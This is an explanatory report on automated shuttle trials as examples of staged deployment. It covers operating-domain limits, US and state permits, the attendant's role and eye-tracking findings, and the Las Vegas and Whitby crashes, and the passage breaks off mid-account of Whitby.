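# Public Automated Shuttle Trials and What They Show About Staged Deployment of AI Systems

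## Automated shuttles and the idea of staged deployment

An automated shuttle is a small passenger vehicle, usually for 8 to 15 people, that drives itself on a set route at low speed. Since the mid-2010s, cities, universities, business parks and transit agencies have tested them on short, mapped routes, almost always with a trained attendant on board (some operators say "safety operator") who watches the vehicle and can stop it or drive it. Many sponsors saw the trials as a first stage. If the shuttle did well on its route, it could eventually run without an attendant, and the service could expand to busier streets. This is staged deployment, which means releasing a system under tight limits and loosening them as evidence comes in.

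The vehicles look much alike. *Low-Speed Automated Shuttles* (Cregger, Dawes and colleagues, 2018), a survey for the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, describes a vehicle with a low floor and a high roof, nearly always electric, with seats for four to eight people and standing room for about as many again. It weighs around three tonnes. Its stated top speed is 25 mph (40 km/h) or more, but in practice it cruises at 10 to 12 mph (16 to 19 km/h).

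### How a shuttle drives

A shuttle follows a path that people set in advance. Its software mainly has to determine exactly where the vehicle is on that path and detect anything in the way.

*Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), a brief by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the fullest description of one vehicle, a Navya Arma that ran in downtown Las Vegas. Before the service opened, the shuttle's sensors mapped the route's kerbs, lane markings, stop lines, signs, traffic signals and nearby buildings, along with the slope and curve of the road. In service, the shuttle kept scanning its surroundings and matched the results against the stored map at each point along the path.

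An automated shuttle locates itself largely by lidar, which sends out pulses of laser light and computes the distance to an object from the time the reflection takes to return. The Arma had eight lidar units, with a range of 40 metres under ideal conditions. Satellite positioning gives a second estimate of the shuttle's position. An ordinary receiver can be off by metres, so operators add a correction from a reference station at a known location, which reduces the error to centimetres. An inertial sensor and counters in the wheels track the shuttle's movement between position estimates.

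Manufacturers combined these positioning methods differently. *CASSI Program Development* (Searcy and Good, 2025) reviews North Carolina trials for the state's transport department. In those trials, the Navya shuttle used an on-site satellite antenna, while the EasyMile shuttle refined its position estimate with lidar and upright reference panels. Either way, a shuttle needs landmarks to match against its map. Open countryside has few, as Cregger and colleagues point out, and a snowbank can change a street's appearance enough to disrupt the matching.

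The lidars also detect obstacles. Navya had programmed the Arma to stop 3 metres short of anything in its path. Shuttles of that generation could barely classify what they detected, so they might respond the same way to a pedestrian, a flock of birds and a bag in the wind. They also could not steer around an obstacle. In the North Carolina trials, the last of which ended in December 2023, the attendant still had to take a hand-held controller, drive until the path was clear and then switch back to automated mode. A change from automated to manual driving is called a disengagement, whether the vehicle or the attendant starts it. The shuttles also needed outside help with traffic lights, so several trials fitted the signals with short-range radios that broadcast the current phase to the shuttle.

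A vehicle that cannot go on driving should reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a reasonably safe state, which for a shuttle is usually a full stop. Some of the engineering for this is simple. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, gives two examples from CityMobil2, a European project that ran shuttles in seven cities. The brakes engage by default and need power to release, so an electrical blackout stops the vehicle. The lowest layer of obstacle detection triggers the emergency brake directly, so it works even if the higher-level software has failed.

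### Levels of automation, and why someone stayed on board

ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the common industry standard, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation in all conditions), of which only three matter for shuttles.

| Level | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system cannot cope |
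| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | System | Human | Human |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when the system requests it |
| 4 | System | System | System |

At all three levels this holds only inside the system's operating domain: the roads, speeds, weather, hours and traffic for which engineers designed it, or in which regulators permit it to work. (The engineering term is "operational design domain".)

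Makers left out the steering wheel and pedals because they designed their shuttles for Level 4. People who ran the same model gave different answers about whether it reached that level. EasyMile's third-generation EZ10 was advertised as capable of Level 4 in certain domains. Searcy and Good class it as "conditional" automation, which is Level 3. Hong, Klauer and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Tools for Low-Speed Automated Vehicle (LSAV) Transit Readiness of the Area*, expected Level 2 when they put one on public roads. After frequent disengagements and regular interventions, they concluded that it was not yet operating at Level 4 on routes of moderate complexity.

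The standard causes some of the confusion because it defines each level by the roles the design assigns to the human and the machine, not by how well they perform them. A driver who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver. By the same logic, a maker can describe a shuttle as Level 4 even if an attendant takes over many times a day. The level reflects what the shuttle is designed to do, so trial data are needed to judge how well it drove.

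Shuttles without steering wheels still needed attendants, mostly because the vehicles got stuck. Schrank (2024), at the German Aerospace Center, names ambiguous object detection and deadlocks among the situations that still require a person. Attendants also helped passengers with wheelchairs, since early ramps were manual. The law mattered too, but less directly. US vehicle safety standards assume controls such as a brake pedal, so each North Carolina shuttle ran under a federal exemption for one route, with a speed cap of 12 mph. But Cregger and colleagues found no federal agency that explicitly required an attendant, and they expected the decision to fall mainly to the states.

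CityMobil2 is the clearest example of the gap between design and practice. According to the project, its vehicles "simply have no driver", but a human operator rode in them during every demonstration, partly to satisfy regulators and partly to make up for the system's limits.

### From CityMobil2 to automated vans

Driverless minibuses are older than these trials. The ParkShuttle in the Netherlands began linking a business park to a metro station in 1999. It used magnets in the roadway to steer and, by 2018, ran without staff on board. But such systems needed partly or completely separate tracks, and authorities certified them much like automated railways.

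CityMobil2, which ran from 2012 to 2016, aimed to show that similar technology could work on ordinary streets. Some cities had approached this slowly. La Rochelle, on the French Atlantic coast, held short tests in a small closed area in 2008, then a three-month demonstration on an open urban route in 2011, for three hours a day (Graindorge, 2015, *La Rochelle’s ARTS demonstration within CityMobil2*). Early Navya vehicles ran in a separate European project, where up to eight passengers reclined against cushions in an open vehicle (Christie, Koymans and Chanard, 2016, *Pioneering Driverless Electric Vehicles in Europe*).

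The seven CityMobil2 demonstrations took place between 2014 and 2016 and lasted a few months each. The project procured two fleets of six ten-passenger vehicles, one from the French firm Robosoft and one from EasyMile. The vehicles drove at about 10 km/h, covered more than 26,000 km in total and carried over 60,000 passengers.

The Arma, the EZ10 and the Olli appear repeatedly in the trials that followed. The French companies Navya and EasyMile made the Arma and the EZ10 respectively, and the American company Local Motors made the Olli. Switzerland's PostBus put two Armas on public roads in Sion in June 2016, after six months of testing that began on a closed road. Many US projects received their first vehicles in 2016 and 2017.

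By the beginning of August 2018, Cregger and colleagues had logged more than 260 automated shuttle demonstrations and pilots worldwide. This count is a poor measure of how much testing took place, though people often use it as one, because it includes projects that existed only as plans. Roughly half of the deployments were demonstrations lasting from a few hours to several days, often for a conference. There were a few dozen active pilots, and most used one or two vehicles. US figures from the National Academies, which studied the shuttles for public transport agencies, also include many plans: 18 services were running in August 2019, 7 were complete and 45 were in planning. By October 2020, more than 300 US projects were at some stage of development, some of them without a formal plan.

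Expected ridership had little to do with this growth. None of the cities and transit agencies that the National Academies' researchers interviewed reported doing a market analysis of potential riders, and most named innovation as a priority. Sponsors told Cregger's team that they wanted to stay competitive with other cities.

Ordinary vans soon became an alternative to purpose-built shuttles. In August 2018, Arlington, Texas, finished a year with two EZ10s on off-street trails and announced that it would next use three Nissan vans fitted with automated driving equipment, which could travel at up to 35 mph. Such vans have a driver's seat and are already built to road safety standards. Later projects also automated conventional vans and buses. The Federal Transit Administration's *Transit Bus Automation Quarterly Update Q1 2024* (2024) reports that in early 2024 Perrone Robotics opened a one-year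 service with an automated van at the Philadelphia Navy Yard, and the companies Karsan and ADASTEC won approval to run an automated bus in Stavanger, Norway. The bus maker MAN planned to pilot an automated city bus with a safety driver in Munich from 2025, according to the trade outlet Sustainable Bus. After four shuttle pilots, North Carolina expected to look next at full-size buses and vans.

### The usual stages

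Sponsors differed in the details, but their plans had a common order.

1. Commissioning. The operator maps the route, tunes the vehicle to it and tests without passengers. CityMobil2 had an eight-step approval procedure that began with a list of hazards, went on to the effects of component failures, then to weather and operating hours, then to manuals and staff training, and ended in dry runs. Its seventh step required safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This stage can be slow: in Contra Costa County, California, two EZ10s went from a former military base to the car parks of a business park, and started tests in mixed traffic in March 2018, more than two years after the announcement.

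2. Passengers with an attendant. The service opens, and the operator records ridership, disengagements and uptime, which is the hours of service actually run divided by the hours scheduled.

3. Remote supervision. Staff watch or assist the vehicles from a control centre instead of from inside them. Some European demonstrations tried parts of this early. When a shuttle halted at an obstacle, a control-room operator checked the cameras and, if the route was clear, sent a command to continue. That is a good deal less than remote driving. Navya could in principle have steered the Las Vegas shuttle from its centre in Lyon, but network delay would have made this unsafe and the company did not do it.

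4. No attendant. Here the savings are supposed to arrive. With an attendant aboard, Cregger and colleagues judged, a shuttle would probably cost more to run than an ordinary van with a driver. They also called the path to this stage unclear.

5. More routes. CityMobil2's planners wanted approvals to carry over, so that a road situation certified in one city would not need a second certification elsewhere under the same conditions. Jacksonville, Florida, planned to put shuttles on its elevated people-mover track and then bring them down ramps to street level.

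Real projects did not keep strictly to this order. Sion extended its route to the train station, and Las Vegas enlarged its loop from two blocks to three, with attendants still on board. The stages can be described by two separate limits, one on how much the vehicle may do without a person and one on how difficult its surroundings may be. The CityMobil2 planners described their strategy in these terms. In their account, carmakers start on any road with a driver and remove the driver in the long term, whereas shuttles start without a driver in protected lanes and need to move out of them. In practice, the shuttle trials started with both limits in place.

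### What staging is supposed to deliver

The argument for staged deployment is that it keeps early harm small and that each stage provides evidence for the next. A shuttle travelling at 16 km/h on a fixed loop, with an attendant aboard to stop it, can do only limited damage, and a software fault cannot appear on every street at once while a city has only one or two shuttles. Cregger and colleagues say that operators need experience and data from each site before they can phase out the attendant. A project is ready for the next stage when it has enough evidence of safety and usefulness.

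These promises can conflict. Tight limits reduce harm by excluding difficult situations, some of which the next stage will include. Passenger surveys had this problem as early as 2018. Cregger and colleagues warned that because every pilot then had an attendant on board, the surveys were of limited use for judging whether people would share an unattended vehicle with strangers, for example at night.

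Developers of general AI systems face the same kind of choice. A company with a newly trained model must decide who gets it first, which tools the model may use, whether a person must approve its actions, and what results would justify relaxing those limits. The company might start with a few hundred testers or open the model to the public on the first day. It might let the model send payments itself or only draft them for an employee to check.

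## How a shuttle's operating domain is restricted

An operating domain consists of separate limits on route, manoeuvres, speed, weather, hours and road type, and no single authority sets them all. The Navya shuttle in Las Vegas in 2017 is a useful case because the NTSB recorded its limits and, for most of them, who was responsible.

| Limit | Las Vegas, 2017 | Who set it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Route | A 0.6-mile (1 km) downtown loop, with an alternative that reached Las Vegas Boulevard | The operator Keolis, the maker Navya and the sponsor AAA, a motoring association, with input from the city |
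| Manoeuvres | Right turns only; no steering around obstacles | The same planners chose the turns; the obstacle limit came with the vehicle |
| Speed | At most 25 km/h (16 mph) | The NTSB does not name anyone |
| Weather | No fog, snow or ice; rain allowed | Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
| Hours | Night driving allowed | Nevada DMV |
| Road type | Urban streets only; no complex urban environments, highways, residential areas, or unpaved or unmarked roads | Nevada DMV |

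The licence terms that the NTSB lists do not include the right turns or the speed cap. The DMV restricted the weather and the kind of road and left the rest to the people running the service. It issued the licence on 7 August 2017, five days after Keolis applied. On the application form, Keolis had to affirm that the vehicle was safe and could alert its operator to take over if the technology failed. Five days left the state little time to test anything, so the licence is best read as a list of the conditions in which Nevada would not rely on Keolis's assurances.

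In 2013, the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.100* required the DMV to restrict testing to specified geographic areas. The current *Chapter 482A* no longer includes this requirement. It allows the DMV to fine violators up to $2,500, and a provision from 2017 bars local governments from imposing their own requirements on automated vehicles. A Nevada city that wants a say over a shuttle's route therefore has to join the project as a partner, as Las Vegas did.

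### Route and manoeuvres

The route is the hardest limit to break because the shuttle relies on a stored map. The Las Vegas shuttle, for example, could not drive itself off the mapped path.

Makers have a large say in choosing those paths. For the off-street trial in Arlington, Texas, EasyMile carried out the site assessment, according to the National Academies. In North Carolina, the state transport department had a shortlist of eight proposed routes, from one to six miles long. According to Searcy and Good, a one-mile route at N.C. State University went first because the university would share the cost, one shuttle was enough to serve the route, and the route fitted the one EasyMile had suggested for the campus. The programme's four pilots used routes of 0.8 to 2.2 miles.

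Planners ruled out left turns more often than any other manoeuvre. Where traffic keeps to the right, a left turn crosses the oncoming lane, and it is "unprotected" if no signal stops oncoming cars. The North Carolina shuttles stopped before each unprotected left turn and waited for the attendant to check the road and press a button on a touchscreen. They did the same at every stop sign. Planners could usually avoid the turns, though not the stop signs. At the University of North Carolina at Charlotte (UNC Charlotte), they did this by changing the route, which made the shuttle's path between stops less direct. Restrictions of this kind lengthen passengers' trips. On a one-way loop of right turns, for example, someone who wants to go back one stop has to ride nearly all the way round.

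North Carolina's planners also preferred paved roads with little traffic, no railway crossings and few places where the shuttle had to merge or change lanes. They had to consider slope too, since hills drain the battery. The team behind a 2020 pilot in Columbus, Ohio, advised others to check gradients early, because a change of slope can cause problems for the sensors and force the team to alter the route late in planning.

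### Speed, weather and hours

Speed caps varied little. The shuttles at the University of Michigan ran at no more than 12 mph (19 km/h), according to Mcity (2018), the university's research centre for automated vehicles, and North Carolina's had the same maximum. Makers advertised speeds of 15 to 25 mph. Searcy and Good attribute the gap to the shuttles' software, which makes them stop suddenly when something is too close or in the way. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at the same braking force a stop from 25 mph takes more than four times the distance of a stop from 12 mph. To stop in the same distance, the shuttle would have to brake more than four times as hard, possibly with passengers standing.

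A speed cap needs little enforcement while the software is driving. In the three North Carolina pilots with data, the highest recorded speed was 12.6 mph. But researchers at Virginia Tech, who ran an EZ10 in 2019, warned that the difference in speed between a shuttle and ordinary cars may create a safety risk in mixed traffic.

Weather limits require someone to judge the conditions and suspend the service. The legal limit may also be looser than the technical one. Nevada allowed shuttles to run in rain, but in North Carolina even light rain could disrupt the sensors and cause sudden stops. Operators in Orlando, Florida, found that their Navya shuttles' sensors did not work well in rain, snow or fog. On a closed track in Minnesota in 2018, an EZ10 treated falling or blowing snow as an obstacle and braked for it. It also lost its position when its tyres slipped on slush, probably because it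 measures its movement partly by counting wheel turns.

Stopping for bad weather is a serious restriction for a public transport service. The Eno Center for Transportation, a policy institute, helped review dozens of pilots. Its *Research on Low Speed Automated Vehicles Demonstrates Their Limitations and Potential* points out that people need transit to get to work whatever the weather, yet the pilots it covers stopped for snow and sometimes for rain.

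Operating hours were often shorter than the law allowed. Nevada permitted night driving, while the North Carolina pilots mostly ran for about six hours on weekdays, with a break in the middle that lasted two hours at UNC Charlotte. In Bond Park, in the town of Cary, the operator started charging the shuttle at midday because the air conditioning was draining the battery on hot days. In Minnesota the battery ran down faster below 0 °F (−18 °C), and the heating drained it further. A timetable can therefore depend on the temperature even where no regulator restricts the hours.

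### The federal permission for imported shuttles

Federal law generally bars the import of vehicles that do not meet all US safety standards, and the Arma and the EZ10 do not. Their operators relied on an exception administered by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The exception is called Box 7, after its box on the import declaration, form HS-7, and it covers research, investigations, demonstrations, training and racing events.

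Carmakers had long used Box 7 for test vehicles. NHTSA's *Reports, Forms and Record Keeping Requirements* (2018) gives a total of 7,319 entries in 2015, of which only 336 needed a letter of permission, because manufacturers of vehicles that meet the standards do not have to request one. In late 2016, NHTSA began receiving applications for vehicles that would drive themselves on public roads, some carrying members of the public. It decided that it needed more information, and applicants now had to give the vehicle's top speed, level of automation, previous testing and any crashes, and state whether a trained operator would be on board and able to take control immediately. NHTSA estimated that it could spend up to ten hours on each of these applications, compared with less than one hour for an ordinary Box 7 request.

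Keolis's application for Las Vegas covered one specific shuttle, a three-block area open to normal traffic, and a period of almost exactly a year. NHTSA approved it in September 2017 with conditions. Keolis had to comply with all state and city requirements and put labels inside and outside the shuttle warning that it did not meet every federal standard. Keolis had 24 hours to report a crash, a near miss or a case the system could not handle without modification. When the permission ran out, Keolis had 30 days to prove it had exported or destroyed the shuttle.

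Besides the single route and the 12 mph cap, the North Carolina permissions specified a research and demonstration purpose. An operator had to give NHTSA at least seven days' notice of any change and wait for the agency to review it, even to run at different times, shorten the route or drive the same loop in the opposite direction. North Carolina decided that the federal terms overrode its own 2017 law on automated vehicles, although its motor vehicle division still inspected and registered each shuttle. The legal limits on where and when a North Carolina shuttle could run therefore came mainly from the federal government, whereas Nevada wrote weather and road types into a state licence.

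Getting a route approved could take several rounds. The Columbus team recommended sending NHTSA a short testing route before the full one, because the exemption has to be in place before the shuttle can enter the country. NHTSA might also require safety measures before approving a route.

NHTSA relies on operators for most of the reporting, but it can act when it learns of a breach. In March 2018 it gave Transdev permission to import an EZ10 for a demonstration at Babcock Ranch, a community in south-west Florida. Transdev then used the shuttle to carry children to school. NHTSA called this use unlawful, ordered Transdev to stop at once, and warned of civil penalties, loss of the permission and forced export of the vehicle. Transdev agreed to stop. NHTSA objected to the passengers and the purpose, because school buses must meet their own strict standards and Transdev had never disclosed that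 it meant to use the shuttle as one. A shuttle can therefore breach its permission even when it drives on an approved street at an approved speed.

Box 7 also limits what a successful trial can lead to. NHTSA's application form allows one year, with extensions up to five years in total, and the purpose must remain one of those on the list. Even after a faultless year, a shuttle has no right under Box 7 to become a permanent commercial service. That requires a separate General Exemption, which involves a public notice, a comment period and a published decision.

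NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles for over 360 projects between 2016 and 2025. Vehicles built in the United States were not eligible for the same exemption until April 2025, when NHTSA opened it to them for non-commercial research and demonstration (NHTSA, 2025). For General Exemptions, the agency has begun to set operating terms that it can widen later.

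### Why a fixed route does not fix the conditions

The shuttle follows a fixed, mapped route, but the street around it keeps changing. A change can interfere with map matching or be detected as an obstacle.

Plants often caused trouble. At the Wright Brothers National Memorial, on the North Carolina coast, the shuttle slowed down near tall grass, which had to be mown more often. The Cary pilot ran from March to June, and the roadside vegetation needed trimming as winter turned to spring. Standing water and small insects could also set off the sensors. Testers on a disused airfield in New Jersey found the opposite problem with a Navya shuttle. Its lidars had blind spots high up and low down, so it might hit a hanging branch or rubbish on the road.

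A shuttle that cannot steer around obstacles is far more sensitive to changes along its route than a car. If a van is parked slightly over the edge of the lane, a human driver moves over by half a metre, but an automated shuttle is held up until the attendant steps in or the van leaves. Much of the work of keeping the shuttle inside its operating domain therefore falls to people who don't work on the shuttle itself, such as the crews who mow the verges, clear debris and deal with badly parked cars.

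Roadworks are harder to manage. If they change the surroundings significantly, the operator has to remap the route, and if they force a diversion, it also has to map the other streets. Federal notice of at least a week is also required, so a road closure that a bus driver could get round in minutes may stop a shuttle for days. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Organizations considering low-speed automated shuttles should have a good understanding* (2018) advises communities to map several possible routes before opening. This helps with foreseeable closures, but it would have helped less on Treasure Island in San Francisco, where a 2023 pilot ended early because continuing construction had made the surroundings so complex.

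Other people are the least predictable part of the route. In Orlando, passers-by stopped the shuttles to take photographs and talk to the attendant. In Las Vegas, the truck that hit the shuttle was reversing into an exit-only alley. Its driver, who had 15 years' experience of the area, described this as normal procedure. A survey of the street would record the alley's direction of travel but not that a delivery driver regularly backed into it.

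### The argument for dedicated lanes

One response is to give the shuttle its own lane. Based on the North Carolina pilots, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Future automated shuttle deployments should incorporate route design features* (2025) recommends dedicated lanes and simplified surroundings to reduce disengagements and make the service more reliable. This is plausible, because a slow, cautious vehicle has fewer conflicts if others can't overtake it, cut in or park in front of it.

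The evidence for a dedicated lane is weaker than the recommendation implies. All four North Carolina pilots ran in mixed traffic, so they offer no comparison with a dedicated lane. Searcy and Good write only that a lane "may have reduced disengagements". The causes of disengagement they list also suggest that the benefit would vary by site. At UNC Charlotte, common causes included other road users and failed communication with the traffic lights. In Cary, the common causes were failed communication with the lights and loss of signal, neither of which a lane would have prevented.

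A dedicated lane works as a restriction only if someone keeps it clear, and it usually stops being separate where roads cross. NHTSA approved Orlando's shuttles to run in a dedicated bus lane, and the service stopped whenever parked vehicles or construction blocked the lane for long. The shuttles could not join the traffic next to it because the permission covered only the lane. They also crossed junctions more slowly than ordinary vehicles, and the project team concluded that the city might have to adjust the signals so that a shuttle could get across before the light turned red.

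A second objection would hold even if the lane worked perfectly. If no car ever merges in front of a shuttle, the shuttle will record no failures with merging cars, but its sponsor won't learn how it would cope with them. If the next stage is a service in ordinary traffic, a year of good results in a lane is weak evidence for moving on. Eno reports that the pilots it reviewed rarely operated in mixed traffic, so evidence of how shuttles handle it was already scarce.

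The relevance of results from a separate track depends on where the service is meant to run. The ParkShuttle in the Netherlands was built for a separate track and stayed on one, and the operator of a service like that needs results from a separate track. A sponsor who expects to keep the lane permanently can make the same case, but should then compare the shuttle with an ordinary bus in the same lane. The bus would also run faster and more reliably there, so without that comparison the lane's benefits would be attributed to the shuttle.

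A sponsor that wants to move its shuttle into traffic could keep a dedicated lane on only part of the route and count disengagements separately on the stretches with and without it. This would make the service somewhat less reliable, but it would show how much of the good performance was due to the lane.

### Limits that follow from tests and limits that follow from weakness

Official definitions of an operating domain are based on the conditions a system is designed for. Nevada defines the domain as the conditions in which a system is "designed to properly operate". *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), NHTSA's proposal for a voluntary national scheme, defines it as the conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". As with the levels of automation, a maker can satisfy either definition by stating its intentions, whether or not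 the shuttle works properly in those conditions.

To validate an operating domain, testers need to run the shuttle under each listed condition, including conditions near the limit, and set the limit where performance drops. The Minnesota trial came close to this for weather. Testers ran the EZ10 on a closed track in winter, found that it performed as expected in clear conditions, and identified what went wrong in snow, slush and severe cold. An operator can cite these results when suspending service for snow, and a manufacturer that claims to have fixed the problem can repeat the test.

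Planners set many route limits by removing whatever the shuttle handled badly and running the service on what was left. Utah's transport department, which moved an EZ10 between eight sites in 2019 and 2020, concluded that the shuttle "needs a very simple environment to operate safely". The Columbus team advised designing routes to minimise intervention by the attendant. This is sensible for a service carrying passengers, but it means that a low count of interventions partly measures how well the planners chose the route. Even on a carefully chosen route in North Carolina, the shuttle could not manage alone, and attendants still had to take over during normal service.

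The two kinds of limit can be worded identically. "Right turns only" might mean that the maker had tested left turns and found an unacceptable failure rate, that nobody had tried them, or that the shuttle had no way to judge a gap in oncoming traffic. According to the NTSB, the Las Vegas planners wanted fewer conflicts with oncoming traffic, which is compatible with all three explanations. The difference matters when the sponsor wants to drop the limit. If the shuttle depends on a person to press a button before every unprotected left turn, more loops of right turns will not bring it closer to turning left on its own.

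NHTSA's 2025 proposal would have an independent body assess each applicant's safety case for a specified environment. The agency wrote that acceptance would still not mean the technology had been validated. This caution applies even more to earlier permits. Keolis's shuttle in Las Vegas was licensed to carry passengers in the rain, but Keolis had tested it there for three weeks before opening, in October and early November, when the desert city was unlikely to get much rain.

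## What the attendant does and how the role has failed

Planners could not remove every difficulty from a route, so they relied on an attendant to handle the rest. In Las Vegas, Navya, AAA and the city all required one, although Nevada had changed its law in June 2017 to let fully automated vehicles run with nobody inside if they could reach a minimal risk condition. The NTSB describes the Las Vegas attendant's work in detail.

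| Task | How the Las Vegas attendant did it |
| --- | --- |
| Start the vehicle | Switched on automated mode; the system then determined when it was safe to leave |
| Watch | Checked that the shuttle was working properly and looked out for people around it |
| Stop it | Requested the scheduled stops; in an emergency, pressed one of two buttons on the wall opposite the doors |
| Drive it | Used a hand-held controller to get around obstacles, park, and load the shuttle onto a tow truck |
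| Help passengers | Received them, worked the doors and kept them safe on board |
| Report faults | Called Navya's control centre in France by intercom; also reported damage and injuries |

Attendants elsewhere did more than this. *Understanding Operator Influence in Automated Urban Shuttle Buses*, which is based on interviews and observation, lists "psychologist" and road safety educator among their roles.

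Driving the shuttle by hand is hard, particularly when returning it to automated mode. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a 13-week pilot for older and disabled people in which attendants often had to drive around parked cars and roadworks. Before switching back, the attendant had to bring the shuttle to within three metres of its path and within 10 degrees of the right direction. If the shuttle had lost track of its position and the attendant had not noticed, it could brake hard or turn sharply. In one case it swerved by nearly 45 degrees and almost threw the attendant off the seat.

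That seat had no backrest. The screen showing satellite reception and sensor data was above the attendant's head, so reading it meant looking away from the road. *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations* (Fox and Martelaro, 2025) reports similar problems at a company running shuttles in several US cities. Attendants there had poorly cushioned seats, kept twisting round to see outside, and had to raise their arms to use the display. The emergency call button connected them to a support centre overseas instead of the company's own monitoring staff. Designing for Level 4 probably explains much of this, since a maker that expects the vehicle to need no driver has little reason to build a good place for one.

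### Why watching is hard

Automation takes over the routine part of driving and leaves the attendant with the rare, difficult moments. According to Fox and Martelaro, the attendant's driving skills are likely to fade, and the attendant may lose track of which mode the vehicle is in or may not know what is happening outside at the critical moment. Over long uneventful periods, the attendant also learns that looking is usually unnecessary.

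The best measurements come from Linköping, Sweden, where three shuttles run a 3.7 km route through a university campus and a suburb. Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, studied all eight attendants, experienced bus drivers with four days of extra training from the shuttle makers. In May 2021, each wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of an afternoon shift. The researchers had decided beforehand which directions a person must check at six places on the route to supervise the shuttle safely.

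The attendants nearly always looked ahead, but they failed to look left in 21% of the cases where they should have, right in 38% and behind in 58%. They spent about 3% of the time looking at their phones, mostly while the shuttle was pulling in at one bus stop. They did some of their work tasks on the phone, though the researchers considered that stop a poor place to do them.

Sleepiness does not explain the missed glances. The attendants mostly gave low ratings on a nine-point sleepiness scale, where 9 means fighting sleep, although their ratings rose by about one point in 50 minutes. In a separate two-month study in 2023, attendants rated themselves sleepy in only about 1% of shifts, even though 27% of shifts followed a night of less than six hours' sleep.

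Ahlström and colleagues suggest that the attendants relied too much on the shuttle, could not stay attentive for long, or both. The shuttles had been running for over a year by then, so the attendants knew them well. The attendants may also have noticed more than was recorded, because eye-tracking glasses miss what a person sees from the corner of the eye. This could explain some of the missed looks to the side, but it less easily explains those to the area behind the vehicle.

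The cabin display creates a further problem because it shows only what the shuttle has detected. An attendant who watches it can slow the shuttle before it brakes hard, but a cyclist the shuttle has failed to detect will not appear on the display. The attendant is there partly to catch such failures, and has to look out of the window to do so.

British attendants gave a more reassuring account. For *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (2024), Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst interviewed all six bus drivers who supervised an automated minibus in Oxfordshire in 2023. None reported trouble concentrating, most thought the two-hour shifts could be longer, and the service had no safety incidents. However, the drivers usually worked in pairs and swapped places every hour or two, and the minibus had a proper driver's seat. They also thought anyone working alone would need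 frequent breaks.

The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. The Swedish attendants also felt alert, and only eye tracking showed how often they failed to look. Flower and colleagues had no such measurements and acknowledge this as a limitation, since people have difficulty reporting what they did not notice. The managers in Linköping had handpicked the attendants for health and dedication and let them take short breaks when they needed to, and Ahlström and colleagues regard their results as a best case.

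Some attendants have too little to do, but others find the job stressful. Zhong and colleagues describe attendants under considerable stress because the shuttle could brake without warning and they constantly had to decide whether to take over. Fox and Martelaro found the same stress at a site with complex traffic. Better automation would relieve it, but would also make the job more like passive monitoring, which people do badly.

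Even an attendant who is paying full attention may not be able to correct a fault that develops too quickly. On 29 August 2025, an automated bus in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, was travelling at about 20 km/h with a driver, two other crew members and 12 passengers when it suddenly turned left and hit a tree. Three people suffered minor injuries. According to Tokyo Metropolitan Government's official account of the collision, *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025), the software had read an out-of-date target position because of a design flaw dating from its development. The collision avoidance function did not activate. At 20 km/h a bus covers 5.6 metres every second, so a driver has very little road in which to notice, understand and correct a swerve. Driving slowly gives attendants more time, but it helps less with a sudden turn than with an obstacle some way ahead.

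### Las Vegas: no usable control at hand

On 8 November 2017, its first day of carrying passengers, the Las Vegas shuttle turned onto South 6th Street with an attendant and seven passengers aboard. Ahead of it, a delivery truck was reversing into an alley. The NTSB checked Navya's incident report against the camera recordings and gives this sequence:

1. The shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres and continued to track it.
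2. At 30 metres, the shuttle began to brake.
3. At 3.1 metres, with the shuttle moving at less than 1 mph, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button.
4. The shuttle stopped, but the truck kept reversing. The attendant and passengers waved at the driver, and the attendant hit the window with an open palm.
5. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre struck the lower left of its front end.

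Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles stayed in service.

The emergency stop made almost no difference, because the shuttle was already braking to stop 3 metres from the truck and would have halted within about another 10 centimetres anyway. To warn the truck driver or move the shuttle after that, the attendant needed the hand-held controller, which had the horn on it and was required for manual mode. The controller was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin, and the attendant never took it out.

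A horn might well have prevented the collision. The truck driver had seen the shuttle approaching, assumed it would stop at a reasonable distance, and then looked the other way, toward a pedestrian in the alley. By the time the driver looked back, the truck was hitting the shuttle. Moving the shuttle out of the way would have been harder. The attendant told investigators that there was very little time and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which was also Keolis's policy.

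The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver backing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away. The one contributing factor it named was that the attendant could not readily take manual control in an emergency. Police cited the truck driver for improper backing.

The attendant saw the truck, felt the shuttle slow down and reacted before the collision, so the fault lay in how the companies had arranged the job rather than in inattention. Keolis had written in its application to NHTSA that trained people would be on board, positioned so that they could take control if needed, but it opened the service with the only means of taking control shut away.

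After the crash, Keolis told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout, which gave them access to the horn. The NTSB does not mention any change to the rule that manual mode was not for emergencies, so it is less clear whether an attendant in the same position would have been expected to drive the shuttle out of the way.

### Whitby: protection lost in manual mode

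The attendant in Whitby, Ontario, had control of the vehicle. The town's shuttle, an Olli made by Local Motors, had begun carrying passengers in November 2021 on a six-kilometre loop from the railway station. At about 3:50 pm on 16 December, it was heading south on Watson Street West when it went out of control, crossed the opposite lane, left the road and hit a tree. The attendant, who was 23 and alone on board, went to a trauma centre with life-threatening injuries. These details come from two police statements that the local outlet Today's Northumberland published as *Durham Police*.

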